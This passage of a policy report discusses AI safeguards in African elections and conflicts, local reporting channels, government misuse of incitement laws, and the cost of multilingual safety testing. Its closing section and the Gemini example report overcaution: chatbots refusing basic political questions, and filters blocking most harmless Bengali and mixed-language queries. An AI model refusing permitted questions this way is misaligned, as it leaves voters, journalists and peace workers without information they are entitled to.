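Governments promised even less at the New Delhi summit. The declaration, which 92 countries endorsed, doesn't contain the word "safety". One working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, though, according to Singh and colleagues. It would be a shared collection of tests for use in the Global South. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, would be a good time to ask what happened to the proposal. For now, the joint tests by government institutes, for which Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks, are a more concrete achievement than anything in the declaration.

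### Before an election

A developer could tighten its safeguards in a country for a few weeks around a vote. Google tried a blunt version in India in 2024, when it restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about the general election. A block like this is easy to apply in any language, but it keeps the chatbot from telling a first-time voter which identity card to bring. Temporary limits also tend to last. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini was still declining some basic political questions.

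Limits on volume do less damage. In 2018, after the lynchings over child-kidnapping rumours, WhatsApp let users in India forward a message to only five chats at a time. In 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. Neither limit required WhatsApp to read messages in Hindi. No one has shown how many attacks the limits prevented.

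An AI developer could limit how many near-identical political messages one account can produce in the month before a vote. Such a limit would have hindered the Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of 50, although he might have opened more accounts. It would not prevent an account from producing a single inflammatory speech.

A model can also encourage a user to pause before sharing a message. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya and Nigeria in which prompting people to think about accuracy made them less willing to share false claims about Covid. A model asked to translate a warning of an attack could translate it and ask whether the user knows who sent it. The frightened mother would still get her translation, and she might phone someone to check the warning before passing it on.

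Temporary measures suit elections better than wars because an election has a known date. Mali has been at war since 2012, and a developer that kept emergency safeguards in place for that long would, in effect, have made them permanent.

### Someone to call

OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan propagandist shows how much a good contact can achieve, but few local organisations have one. Bhatia and colleagues write that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically, often as an afterthought.

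Social media companies have tried to fix this with reporting channels, with mixed results. Such channels are of little use without staff to read the reports. Meta runs a Trusted Partner programme through which selected organisations can report dangerous posts. In 2023 Internews, a media-support charity in the programme, found that some partners waited months for an answer. Partners in Ukraine could expect one within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Tigray went unanswered for months.

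A phone company would be the most useful partner on fraud. It could remove names and numbers from the scam messages its customers report and send the text to AI developers, who could look for accounts that produced it. Sending information the other way is riskier. If a developer told a phone company which customer had asked its AI to write refund messages, that might draw police attention to an honest shopkeeper.

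Election commissions can quickly confirm whether a polling station has moved, which would help a reviewer enforce Anthropic's ban on false election information. They are less suited to judging political speech, because many opposition parties don't trust them. Material presented as fact-checking may not be independent either. Schroeder and colleagues report that Ethiopia's government has adopted the language of fact-checking for its own messages. A developer would have to find out who was behind an organisation before giving its reports priority.

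People without any such connection need a way to report incidents in their own language. Kenya has a useful precedent. In 2012 and 2013, fighting between Pokomo farmers and Orma herders in the Tana Delta killed more than 100 people, and false rumours helped spread the violence. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity, then helped set up Una Hakika ("Are you sure?" in Swahili). Residents reported rumours by phone or text message, and the team checked them and sent back what it found.

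An AI incident database could work with such services instead of waiting for an English-language newspaper to report an incident. It would have to accept reports from people who only suspect that AI was involved, and most of those suspicions would probably be wrong. A developer could still search its own records for the reported text.

### When the government wants the rule

Stronger rules on incitement may also help governments silence journalists. Ethiopia passed a law against hate speech and disinformation in February 2020, when the country had a serious problem with both. That spring, prosecutors used it against Yayesew Shimelis, a journalist who had reported that the government was preparing 200,000 graves for Covid victims. If a developer had used Ethiopian law to define incitement, it might have closed his account too.

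Enforcing the rules against a government's supporters also risks retaliation. Before Uganda's election in January 2021, Facebook removed a network of accounts linked to the government. Schroeder and colleagues note that the government responded by blocking social media. Opposition supporters lost access along with everyone else, so an action meant to protect the election left voters with less information.

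Schroeder and colleagues want safeguards that protect political speech. They suggest looking for signs of coordination, such as accounts that post the same argument at the same time, because this doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right. They also propose that the African Union and the regional blocs ECOWAS in West Africa and IGAD in East Africa extend their work on election observation and peace mediation to AI-enabled influence campaigns. These bodies would be harder for one president to control, though their members include governments that run such campaigns.

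The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, but the strategy doesn't bind AI companies. The declaration on freedom of expression that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2019 would be more useful for writing reviewer guidance. It lists what states should consider when deciding whether to prohibit incitement: the political context, the speaker's standing with the audience, intent, content, reach, and how likely and imminent the harm is. It also says states shall not prohibit speech that merely offends or lacks civility.

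A developer could adopt this test in place of national laws. Like Benesch's framework, it depends on facts that a chatbot seldom has. But a reviewer in California could use it to refuse a minister's complaint, and the minister would find an African standard harder to dismiss than one written in California.

### What it would cost

No company can test every harm in 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers, with full testing in a few priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends choosing the languages partly by number of speakers and regional threats. That would favour Amharic or Hausa over a language chosen only to add another script to the sample.

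The Forum also warns that testers are scarce, because someone who checks answers about nerve agents in Telugu needs to know both chemistry and Telugu. The shortage is a much weaker excuse for neglecting fraud, since millions of Kenyans know what a false refund message looks like.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a developer tests ten local harms in 30 languages, with 100 harmful requests and 100 similar legitimate ones for each combination, or 60,000 prompts in all. If a native speaker takes 15 minutes to write each prompt, and three others take three minutes each to grade the answer, the work takes

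60,000 × 24 minutes = 24,000 hours.

At $15 an hour, that would cost $360,000. Grading each later model's answers would cost $135,000. Recruitment, training and management could triple these figures, and some prompts would need replacing every year as slang and scams change. This is a lot of money for a university in Kano, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that passed all 100 harmful requests in one combination would probably have a failure rate below about 3% on requests of that kind.

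Developers could make the tests cheaper by underpaying the testers. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some of the text described child sexual abuse and torture, and workers told the magazine that reading it had disturbed them. Azime and colleagues paid their native-speaking annotators, but competitions usually pay only the winners.

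Local testers may face other risks. A tester in Bamako who writes jihadist recruitment notices as part of her work could have trouble explaining them to a soldier who searches her phone. A Luo tester may have to read hundreds of insults against Luos. Fair treatment would include legal help, limits on daily exposure and the right to turn down subjects, all of which cost money.

Over-refusal would harm the people these measures are meant to protect. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of filters that block text when a model rates it as statistically unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. A peace worker asking what a new insult means, or a journalist checking a rumour before it reaches the radio, is likely to mix languages in this way.
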